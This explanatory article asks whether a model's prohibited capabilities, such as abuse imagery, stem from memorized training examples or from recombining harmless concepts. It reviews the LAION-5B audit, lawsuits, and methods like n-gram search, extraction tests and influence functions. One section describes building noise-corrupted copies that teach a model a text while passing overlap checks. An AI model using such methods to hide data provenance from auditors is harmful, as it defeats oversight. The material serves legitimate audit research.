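# Telling recombination from memorized exposure when a model shows a forbidden capability

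## What counts as learned from examples, and what counts as assembled from parts?

Generative AI models sometimes produce content that a law or the developer's own policy prohibits, such as sexual images of children or working knowledge of weapons. This ability is called a forbidden capability, and there are two main explanations for it. In memorized exposure, the capability depends on direct examples, meaning training items that themselves belong to the prohibited category. In recombination, also known as composition, the model joins harmless concepts that it learned separately into something prohibited. What a developer can credibly say about its filters depends on which explanation is correct, as do some questions of legal liability.

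The best-known dispute concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate pictures from written descriptions and that some people have used to make sexual images of children. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that, until that year, anti-abuse researchers thought the models could produce such images only by combining what they had learned from two "separate buckets", adult pornography and innocent photographs of children. Then the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, searched LAION-5B, an index of some 5.8 billion online images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. It found more than 3,200 images of suspected abuse, about one in every 1.8 million. The true share may be higher because the researchers examined only a small portion of the material, as *Child abuse images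 found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) notes.

Stability AI, the London company behind the models, replied that its filters "remove unsafe content from reaching the models". That describes what the filters do, but the company did not quite say that no prohibited image ever got through. It also said that it had not released the older version that the Stanford researchers called the most popular for explicit imagery. In July 2026 the plaintiffs in a US class action added Stability AI as a defendant, according to NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, allege that the company trained its openly released models on child sexual abuse material. Stability AI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

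Even if the plaintiffs are right about the data, that would not mean the models needed those images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, the study behind the Stanford finding, Thiel (2023) tried to measure how far abuse material "may have played a role" in training. The main method was to compare digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse material. A match shows that an image was in the dataset, but not whether a model trained without it would behave differently.

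### How a model acquires anything

A model's training data are the captioned images or text it learns from. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the data better. Afterwards the developer can delete the data and the model will run just as before, which is why nobody can simply open a model and look for a picture.

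Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, and it uses broad data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training that changes the existing weights using selected items. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune the model.

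*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Stable Diffusion image model has three parts: a text encoder that turns the user's prompt into numbers, a denoising network that uses those numbers to turn random noise into a compressed picture, and an autoencoder that expands the compressed picture into a visible one. Training all three is expensive, so developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and take the other two ready-made, with their weights held fixed. A text encoder used this way is called a frozen text encoder. It learned from its own training data, often collected by another organization. If a developer uses "the training data" to mean only the pictures shown to the denoising network, that leaves out part of what the finished system learned from.

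### Where a prohibited output can come from

The simplest origin is verbatim copying. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a common test for it in text, which gives the model the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage and checks whether it generates the next 32 exactly. A near-copy differs from a training item by a crop, a change of colour or a few swapped words, but anyone who saw both would recognize one in the other.

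A model that has seen many direct examples of a category can also generalize within it, producing a new member that matches none of them. For example, a model trained on many photographs of cats can draw a new cat. Creţu and colleagues expect this of any well-fitted model. Such generalization still counts as memorized exposure, even though the model isn't copying, because it learned the capability from direct examples.

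A model can gain a capability through recombination without any direct examples in its training data. Creţu and colleagues split the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material into two component concepts, "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". A model can learn each from pictures that show only one of them, and may then combine the two. They therefore call it "insufficient" to filter out only the abuse images. How readily models combine concepts depends on their data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that variety matters more than quantity. Image models trained on concepts in many different pairings come to represent a picture as a sum of parts, one for each concept, so they can represent an unfamiliar pairing as a new sum.

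Derivation by reasoning goes further, since the model works out, step by step, something that no training item contained. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example: a language model can correctly add two numbers even if that equation was not in its training data. It is less certain whether dangerous knowledge can arise this way from harmless documents. Casper and colleagues describe a "surprising ability" of language models to infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, but they list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

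Finally, the material may come from somewhere other than the model's pretraining data. Creţu and colleagues show that fine-tuning can put a concept back into a model even if the original filtering was perfect. A frozen text encoder may carry in associations from its own training. A language model with a search tool can read the prohibited information when a user asks for it. Users can also supply material themselves. In the suit against Stability AI, the plaintiffs say that the perpetrators used AI tools to alter real photographs of them, so by their account the likeness came from the user and the model supplied only the alteration. In all these cases, a developer could truthfully say that the pretraining data were clean without explaining the output.

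### Where the contrast blurs

Even an exact match with a training item does not prove that the model copied it. Some sequences, such as a list of numbers that rises by one, are so predictable that a model can complete them from the pattern alone. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction and observe that a model can reproduce such a sequence perfectly "even if it never appeared during training".

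Morris and colleagues try to separate the two by measurement. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of that kind of data, and count as "unintended memorization" only what the trained model has over and above the reference. In bits, their estimate for a given passage comes to

log₂ [ max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference ],

where each p is the probability that a model assigns to the passage. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the trained model gives it 1 in 4, the ratio is 256 and the trained model holds 8 bits of memorized information about it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the figure is zero. This disposes neatly of the arithmetic case. For a forbidden capability, though, it answers a slightly different question. In their experiments on text, the reference was a larger model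 that had trained on all the same data and much more. A reference of that sort would itself have learned from the direct examples, so whatever both models generalized from those examples would pass as innocent general knowledge.

The line is also blurry in the training data. A direct example also teaches the component concepts, since it contains both. Other items, such as a written description of a prohibited picture, are indirect evidence, because they fall outside the prohibited category but still help the model towards it. A claim that a dataset contains no direct examples is also only as reliable as the person or method that sorted it. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children, and the best still missed about 6% of the pictures.

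### Two counterfactual questions

Outputs often look the same whatever their origin, so it is better to define the two explanations by what the model would have done with different training data. Would it still show the capability if the direct examples had been absent, with everything else unchanged? Would it still do so if the component concepts had been absent? The answers combine in four ways.

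| Without the direct examples | Without the component concepts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability disappears | Capability persists | Memorized exposure explains it |
| Capability persists | Capability disappears | Recombination explains it |
| Capability persists | Capability persists | Either source is enough, or something else (a search tool, say) supplies it |
| Capability disappears | Capability disappears | The model needs both |

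Retraining a model without the direct examples tests whether the capability depended on them. Testing whether it depended on the components is harder. Every image of child sexual abuse shows a child, so removing all pictures of children also removes the direct examples. To isolate the components, a researcher would have to remove the harmless pictures and keep the criminal ones, which no one can lawfully use to train a model. For this category, the component question will mostly remain a thought experiment or be tested on a harmless proxy concept.

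"Persists" and "disappears" are also too blunt, because a capability is a rate of success. If a model succeeds with probability r on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, a formula that Creţu and colleagues use to express how hard a model is to misuse. Over 300 attempts, that chance is 95% if r is 1% and 26% if r is 0.1%. If removing the direct examples cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%, a developer could rightly say that the capability had nearly gone, and a critic could rightly say that a patient user would still find it.

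*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) shows that both explanations can be true of one model. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, a broad class that included nudity, violence and hate. With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. With 9.6% flagged, 26.4% were. So most of the unsafe output did not depend on flagged examples, but about ten percentage points of it did. Nine in ten of the test prompts were written to provoke unsafe pictures, and the researchers did not test content that is illegal to possess, which they could not lawfully have done. The figures do not show how much of the output in any prohibited category would come from each source.

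### When a finding counts as evidence

A finding favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the finding under one explanation by its probability under the other. The explanations must be mutually exclusive for this calculation to work, so we compare "the capability would disappear without the direct examples" with "the capability would persist without them".

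Finding direct examples of a capability in a large dataset scraped from the web is only weak evidence that the capability depends on them. If it does depend on them, they must be in the dataset, and a good search might find them 95% of the time. But the web contains such material anyway, so the search might succeed 80% of the time even if the model never needed it. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who thought dependence was 50% likely should move only to 54%. A search that found nothing would be more informative. The ratio would be 0.05 / 0.20, and the same person should move from 50% to 20%.

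Much public argument about training data relies on the weaker kind of finding. In August 2026, victims of child abuse sued xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, alleging that it had trained Grok on images of their abuse. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, the plaintiffs argue that abuse images posted on the social network X probably went into the model, because the company's terms treat posts there as training material. If that is correct, it shows exposure, which may matter a good deal in law, but it is little evidence of whether Grok would have behaved differently without the images. Elon Musk's earlier remark that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok is even less relevant to that question, since it concerned what the model produced and not what it had learned from.

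### Different content, different answers

The answer may differ between forbidden capabilities. Across the seven main models that Friedrich and colleagues trained, the rates of sexual content and nudity in the output rose with the share of unsafe training images (a rank correlation of 0.96), but hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. They suggest that some categories require "specific visual knowledge", such as what a naked body looks like, while others depend on "contextual interpretation". A picture can humiliate someone by arranging ordinary people and objects cruelly, and a model can learn what those people and objects look like from harmless data. However, seven models is a small sample, and classifiers may be worse at recognizing humiliation than nudity, which would by itself weaken the correlation.

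Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from recent studies of language models that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build lasting safeguards into a model, whereas filtering out simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. This is roughly what one would expect, since a model can produce rude text with any vocabulary but cannot easily guess a measured quantity it has never read.

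Content rich in specific detail does not have to come from direct examples, though. Sexual images of children are as visually specific as anything in these studies, but lawful pictures of adults and of children may together supply most of the detail.

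## Can a search of the training data or tests on the model settle the question?

The obvious way to find out whether a model learned from direct examples is to search its training data for them. For text, this has become quick. An exact n-gram search finds every occurrence of a given n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive tokens. A modern training set is too long to scan for each query, so the software first builds a suffix array, an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. The software can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

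*OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The tool finds stretches of the model's answer that occur word for word in the 4.6 trillion training tokens, leaving out any stretch that is part of a longer match. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents containing each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole exchange. The process takes about four and a half seconds on average.

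Finding a model's words in the training data doesn't prove that the model got them from there. In one example, OLMo solves a competition math problem, and the tool finds one line of its working in the training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and a model that had learned arithmetic could have written it without ever reading it. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents "as having a causal effect" on the output.

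Exact search can also measure overlap between two collections. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from standard tests for language models. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the data, and "clean" if fewer than 20% did. For one reading test, up to 40% of the entries had leaked onto the web. A developer with a list of prohibited documents could check a training set in the same way.

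A small change of wording breaks the match in an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace, an exact-search tool, did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a method based on overlapping fingerprints, on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

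Near-duplicate search tolerates such changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings, and looks for phrases whose words are close enough to those in the query. A search for "gold medal" can also return "bronze medals". The tool allows for a few extra or missing words and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It found leaked test questions that exact search had missed. But it still matches words in order, so it would probably miss a thorough rewrite or a translation.

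Both methods need something to search for, but a classifier is a program that has learned to recognize a whole category and can score every item in the dataset. It is the only one of these tools that can find a direct example nobody has listed before. But direct examples may be very rare, like the one suspected abuse image per 1.8 million items in LAION-5B. In a dataset of that size, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand would flag nearly 6 million of them, along with some 3,000 real cases. Someone would have to check every flagged image, and very few people may lawfully view images of this kind.

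### The audit of LAION-5B

Thiel's 2023 audit of that dataset combined all of these approaches. LAION-5B contains only links to pictures, with captions and some scores, as Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel's team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash, a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing, with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five requests a second by default. Checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which links to check.

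The first sample, which an outsider had thought suspicious, produced no hits. The team then turned to the pictures that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe, and these did produce hits. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, checked the hits. The team next searched for pictures similar in content to the confirmed cases, which gave it hundreds of thousands of new candidates to submit to PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, flagged possible abuse images that no database listed. Finally, the team compared LAION's records with a list of cryptographic hashes, which match only if two files are identical.

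404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, had earlier written, no doubt accurately, that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for such material and that "none has been found".

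Thiel did not claim that any model needed these direct examples. 404 Media quotes Thiel as saying that the amount of abuse material does not necessarily mean that it "drastically influences" the output beyond the model's ability to combine sexual activity and children, though it "likely does still exert influence". Thiel worried most about repeated copies of one image, because they could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. These were judgements, as the audit did not measure the influence. When Hendrix asked how the problem had come about, Thiel attributed it to the early models having trained on a mixture of pictures of children, pictures of adult sexual activity and the abuse images.

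A given model also may not have learned from everything in a dataset. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that popular models "are trained directly" on the material. Stability AI told 404 Media that its models had used a filtered part of the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest models had used a broad cross-section, including the pictures that LAION's software had scored as unsafe, where most of the abuse images were. So exposure is very likely for the earliest versions and less certain for later ones.

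A search before training can keep a model from seeing the material it finds. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025 from data it had gathered for its AI models, and removed them before training. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that all of those reports came from hash matches to known material. The scan therefore doesn't show how much unlisted material Amazon's data contained.

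LAION, the non-profit organization that had compiled the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023. With the help of the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, it compared its records with 16.2 million hashes of suspected images and links. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that experts had validated. The organization deleted them and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

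The dataset could have contained more than the 2,236 links that LAION calls a "strict upper bound" and cites to refute claims of many thousands. The figure covers only material already on the partner organizations' lists, and LAION matched cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed a resized copy of a listed image at a different address. LAION also argues that the true number is lower because more than half of the links are probably dead. This may well be right for anyone who downloads the images today, but a model trained in 2022 learned from whatever was online then, so links that have since died count equally in establishing what it saw. Thiel, who found about 30% of the links already dead, guessed that the real total was two to five times what the audit had found.

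### What an empty search is worth

Suppose that a developer draws 10,000 items at random from a training set of 2 billion, has experts check each one and finds no direct examples. If the true share of direct examples is p, the chance of drawing none is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

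By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no direct examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate in the full set is about 3/n. For a clean sample of 10,000 the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a set of 2 billion items could still contain up to about 600,000 direct examples.

In the LAION case, there was one suspected image per 1.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have contained none 99.4% of the time. The auditors would have needed a random sample of about 5.4 million to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Finding none in the smaller sample is almost equally likely whether or not the model depends on direct examples, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1 and the result gives no reason to change one's mind. The empty search in the earlier illustration was more informative because it would have found the examples 95% of the time if they were there.

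The rule of three also assumes that the detector recognizes every direct example it checks. If it recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles to 1.2 million. In general, the corrected bound is the original bound divided by the detector's recall, and even the best child-image detector that Creţu and colleagues tested had recall below 100%.

The rule also doesn't apply to a targeted search such as Thiel's. Looking where the material is most likely to be is a good way to find some, but it doesn't limit how much could be elsewhere. Exact search avoids the sampling problem because it covers every token in the training set, but it finds only the strings someone enters. If a developer searches for twenty known documents on a weapon and finds none, the training set could still contain paraphrases of them or other documents on the same weapon.

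### Text that a model completes without having seen it

An exact search of the training data can find no match even for a text that the model can recite. Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this by retraining models in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They first trained language models with the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and counted the 50-token passage as completed if the model continued with exactly the next 25. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, completed 151,598 passages.

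Next, Ken Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. They then made the filter stricter, deleting any 50-token window that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage. This removed about 31% of all the training data, most of it presumably unrelated to the passages, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of them. The proportions changed little between models of 350 million and 2.8 billion weights.

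To find the causes, Ken Liu and colleagues took a few of the surviving passages at random and searched the original data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one, each different enough to pass the filter. Some of the surviving passages came from templates. One genealogy website has the same questions on every surname's page, such as where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. A model trained on the pages for other families can fill in the page for the McSweeneys. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no passage that required what they call "creative generalization".

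The 40% is mostly evidence of memorized exposure rather than recombination. The text the models produced had apparently been removed from the data, but close copies remained because the filter failed to recognize them. A lightly reworded copy still counts as a direct example, so a capability that rests on such copies is a case of memorized exposure. The surname pages are slightly different, because there the model fits a new name into a familiar frame, which is recombination on a very small scale.

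Ken Liu and colleagues also built datasets that teach a model a text without containing it. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. From each text they made up to 2,000 damaged versions, none of which shared a run of n tokens with the original, where n is the length of match the search looks for. They then fine-tuned existing models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights on the damaged versions and tested whether the models could complete the original.

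The results depended on the kind of damage:

- Cutting the text into chunks and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed when the chunks were short.
- Replacing tokens at varying positions with random ones worked extremely well. Even the smallest model reproduced the text word for word when half of the tokens were noise.
- Switching letters at random between capitals and lower case generally worked too, because a model receives "ThIs" and "this" as different tokens.

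A model can still memorize a passage from copies with replaced tokens because different tokens are replaced in each copy. Similarly, a person who read a page a thousand times, with different words blotted out each time, would end up knowing the page. Larger models were generally better than smaller ones at learning from such copies.

A developer who wanted to hide a source could therefore truthfully report that the training data had no n-gram overlap with it. This is not a reason to suspect every developer, since making the damaged copies requires the original, and the researchers did not manage to produce the effect with naturally occurring text. Still, the web is full of excerpts, bad transcriptions and misspelled copies, which are milder versions of those damaged copies.

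### Tests on the finished model

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can usually test only the model. In the simplest test, called an extraction test, they prompt the model with the beginning of a text, check whether it produces the rest, and confirm that the text was in the training data. If they can't confirm that, they have shown only that the model can complete the text.

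A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one failed attempt to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work that allows for repeated attempts. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability of reproducing its ending at least once in n independent attempts is at least p. For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of success on a single attempt by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the ending, without running the attempts.

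When the text is long and unusual, a successful extraction is strong evidence of exposure. Luo and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. Chance and a general knowledge of English are implausible explanations for that. Short passages are harder to judge, and an extraction rate means little without a comparable rate for unseen text. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text, then compared the extraction rate for the training text with the rate for 10,000 passages the models had never seen. As the training set grew, the first rate fell until it almost equalled the second. They conclude that generalization accounted for all the successful extractions at that point.

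Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalize, and found that a model could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If this holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of data, nearly 2,000 times as much. Such a model cannot have stored most of its training data word for word. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough to hold a few thousand particular documents, so the calculation doesn't rule out that the model memorized a specific item.

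Membership inference tries to determine whether a given item was in the training set, without requiring the model to reproduce it. It usually relies on the model's loss on the item, which is low when the model predicts the item well. The simplest version counts every item whose loss is below a set threshold as a member. Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues identified members with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but could not extract any passages.

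But that works only when the training set is small relative to the model. For a model with about 1.6 billion weights, the score was 0.96 with 19 million training examples and 0.55 with 171 million. Morris and colleagues calculate that the score for an average item would be about 0.5 in today's language models, which are trained on at least 100 tokens per weight. Very unusual or frequently repeated items may still stand out.

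Some published results have looked better than this, partly because of flawed benchmarks. A benchmark for membership inference needs one group of texts that the model was trained on and another that it was not, and the two should be alike in every other way. Ken Liu and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who found that existing test collections often fail this condition. For instance, if the members are news articles from 2022 and the non-members are from 2024, a method can score well using the dates alone, without any information from the model. The same difficulty arises in a real dispute, because measuring how often a test would wrongly implicate a developer requires comparable texts that the developer certainly did not use. The plaintiff in a lawsuit may have no way to find them.

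Counterfactual memorization comes closest to the question of what a model would have done with different data. Zhang and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, write it as

mem(x) = E[L(x) | x not in the training set] − E[L(x) | x in the training set],

where L(x) is a model's loss on item x, and E is the average over many models trained on different random selections of the data. If models that saw the item have an average loss of 1.0 on it and models that did not see it have 2.4, the memorization is 1.4. For a sum that any of the models can do anyway, it is about zero. This makes it a much better measure than a completion test, but a very expensive one.

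Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of the pairs, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came in groups of five with the same question and almost the same answer. Unique pairs had an average memorization of 1.41, compared with 0.50 for pairs with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers more closely, scoring 0.36 on a common measure of textual similarity, compared with 0.07 for the unique answers.

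Each near-duplicate seemed to matter little because, when it was missing from the training set, the model learned much the same thing from the others. Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend measuring every training item's influence on the target, not just the target's influence on itself. For a unique item, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, compared with only 1.3 times for an item with near-duplicates. They found the same pattern in a well-known collection of small photographs, where one picture influenced the model's handling of a second, nearly identical picture almost exactly as much as the second picture itself did.

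### From copied items to learned categories

A category of prohibited content is in some ways an extreme case of the same substitution. Suppose a model trained on 3,000 different direct examples and could not produce the content without them. Removing any one would barely affect the capability, because 2,999 others would remain. A tester may find no image that the model can reproduce, membership inference may do no better than guessing, and the counterfactual memorization of each item may be small. These results would all be correct, but the capability would still depend completely on the examples as a group. The bit-counting method of Morris and colleagues cannot reveal this dependence either, because it leaves out whatever a model has generalized.

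A positive result can mislead too. If a model reproduces a prohibited document word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that document or a close copy. That may be all that matters to a victim or a copyright owner. But the model might have been able to produce other content in the same category from component concepts alone, even if it had never been trained on the document.

To test whether the wider capability depends on the direct examples, one has to change two things in the formula for counterfactual memorization. The single item x becomes the whole group of direct examples, S, and the loss on an item becomes r, the rate at which the model produces the prohibited content when asked:

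effect of S = E[r | S in the training set] − E[r | S not in the training set].

The closer this effect is to the full rate r, the more the capability depends on the direct examples. The effect can't be measured from a dataset or a finished model alone, because that requires training at least one more model without S. Meeus and colleagues could train 1,000 models only because the models were small and the training sets tiny.

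## How do influence functions trace an output to training examples?

Influence functions estimate how removing a training item would change a model, without retraining it. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates how the finished model would change if one item counted very slightly less in training, then scales that change up to the item's full weight. It needs only the final weights and the training data, so a developer who has kept both can in principle score every item.

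### The formula

Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training item z. Training on N items looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss J as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. At the minimum, J is flat in every direction, so ∇J(θ*) = 0.

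Now give item z slightly less weight, by an amount ε. The quantity to minimize becomes J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and the best weights move to a new point θ(ε), where

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*), so dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Item z has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing it completely means setting ε to 1/N. The last step is to choose a behaviour f, such as the probability of a particular output, and apply the chain rule:

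change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ*), is the gradient of the loss on training item z at the trained weights θ*. Training moves weights against this gradient, so without the item they would shift back along it. An item that the model predicts perfectly has almost no gradient, so its influence score is close to zero.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a training example's gradient into a change in the model's weights. The same gradient changes a weight less when the rest of the data constrain that weight tightly, because the loss then curves steeply around its current value.

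The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f(θ*), measures how changes in the weights affect the output in question. An item can change the weights a lot and still score zero if those changes leave f unchanged. Some researchers calculate the effect of adding an item instead of removing it, which only reverses the sign. From here on, a high score means that the item supports the behaviour.

### A model with one weight

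Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y = wx. It is trained on three points, (1,1), (1,1) and (2,4), with a loss of ½(wx − y)² on each. Least squares gives w = Σxy / Σx² = 10/6, or about 1.667.

The loss gradient at (2,4) is x(wx − y) = 2 × (3.333 − 4) = −1.333, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 6/3 = 2. The estimated change in w from removing (2,4) is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−1.333) = −0.222, giving a new w of 1.444. But the two remaining points both lie on the line y = x, so refitting without (2,4) gives w = 1.0. If the behaviour of interest is the prediction at x = 3, its gradient with respect to w is 3, so it changes three times as much as w. The estimated fall is from 5.0 to 4.33, but the prediction actually falls to 3.0.

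| Removed | True new w | Estimated new w | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,4) | 1.000 | 1.444 | −0.667 | −0.222 |
| One copy of (1,1) | 1.800 | 1.778 | +0.133 | +0.111 |
| Both copies of (1,1) | 2.000 | 1.889 | +0.333 | +0.222 |

The estimates are too small because the Hessian still includes the removed item. The point (2,4) contributes 4 of the 6 units of Σx², which is two-thirds of the curvature that constrains w. Removing the point would reduce the curvature, but the formula calculates the change in w as if the curvature stayed the same. In this model the estimate always equals the true change multiplied by the share of curvature that remains, which is one third for (2,4). So the formula is least accurate for an unusual item that determines part of the model almost by itself, such as the only document in the data that contains a particular fact.

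Redundant training examples cause a different error. Removing both copies of (1,1) shifts w by 0.333, but their separate influence estimates sum to 0.222. Even exact retraining, with one copy removed at a time, would give changes that sum to only 0.267, because the other copy stays in the training data each time.

The gap can be much larger for a larger group. Suppose that 99 identical direct examples, all (1,1), are the only data that bear on w, and that a mild penalty of ½w² pulls w towards zero. Training gives w = 99/100 = 0.99. Without the group, w would be 0. At w = 0.99, each example has a gradient of only 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the total curvature is 100, so the estimated effect of removing one is −0.0001. The 99 estimates sum to −0.0099, a hundredth of the true change. The model fits the examples so closely that their gradients are nearly zero, so an analyst who added up the scores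 would conclude that the group hardly mattered.

### Why the score is not a prediction of retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Linear models can meet these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting mismatch into five parts:

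- A network has many minima, so retraining from scratch may end at a different one, whereas the formula describes movement around the present one.
- H often has no usable inverse, so practitioners add a damping term, which has the side effect of tying the weights to their present values.
- Developers stop training early, so the retrained model also reflects training that was never finished.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
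- Software can only approximate the inverse.

The first three factors accounted for most of the mismatch in every network the researchers tested. They removed single items from the training data of several image classifiers and compared the estimated change in test loss with the actual change after retraining from scratch. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, so the estimates were useless for predicting the effect of removing an item.

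The same estimates did closely match something else, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response. Let θˢ be the weights at which training stopped. The response is the set of weights θ that minimizes

(average of D over the training data) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the new predictions are from the finished model's, and is zero when they agree. The middle term rewards worse performance on item z. The last term keeps the weights near their original values, with a strength λ set by the damping. Together, the terms describe nudging the finished model to do worse on one item while changing as little else as possible. Correlations with the model's response to this nudge ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped formula as the exact influence for a different object, not as a poor approximation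 to the original one.

Bae and colleagues argue that this different object is still useful, for instance for finding mislabelled data, and that retraining is a noisy standard because it mixes the effect of the missing item with the effect of training for longer. That is a fair defence, but it does not help much in judging whether a capability would exist without the direct examples. For common kinds of loss, the D term is equivalent to training on the original inputs with the finished model's own predictions as the correct answers, so the target includes whatever the model has already learned from the direct examples. The score therefore measures how sensitive an existing capability is to one item, and is little evidence of whether the capability would have arisen without it.

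The error from the straight-line approximation was small for single items but rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) defines the same response for a whole group by summing the middle term over its members, and compares group estimates with that response instead of with the results of retraining. A method can therefore score well on such a test and still fail to predict the effect of retraining without the group.

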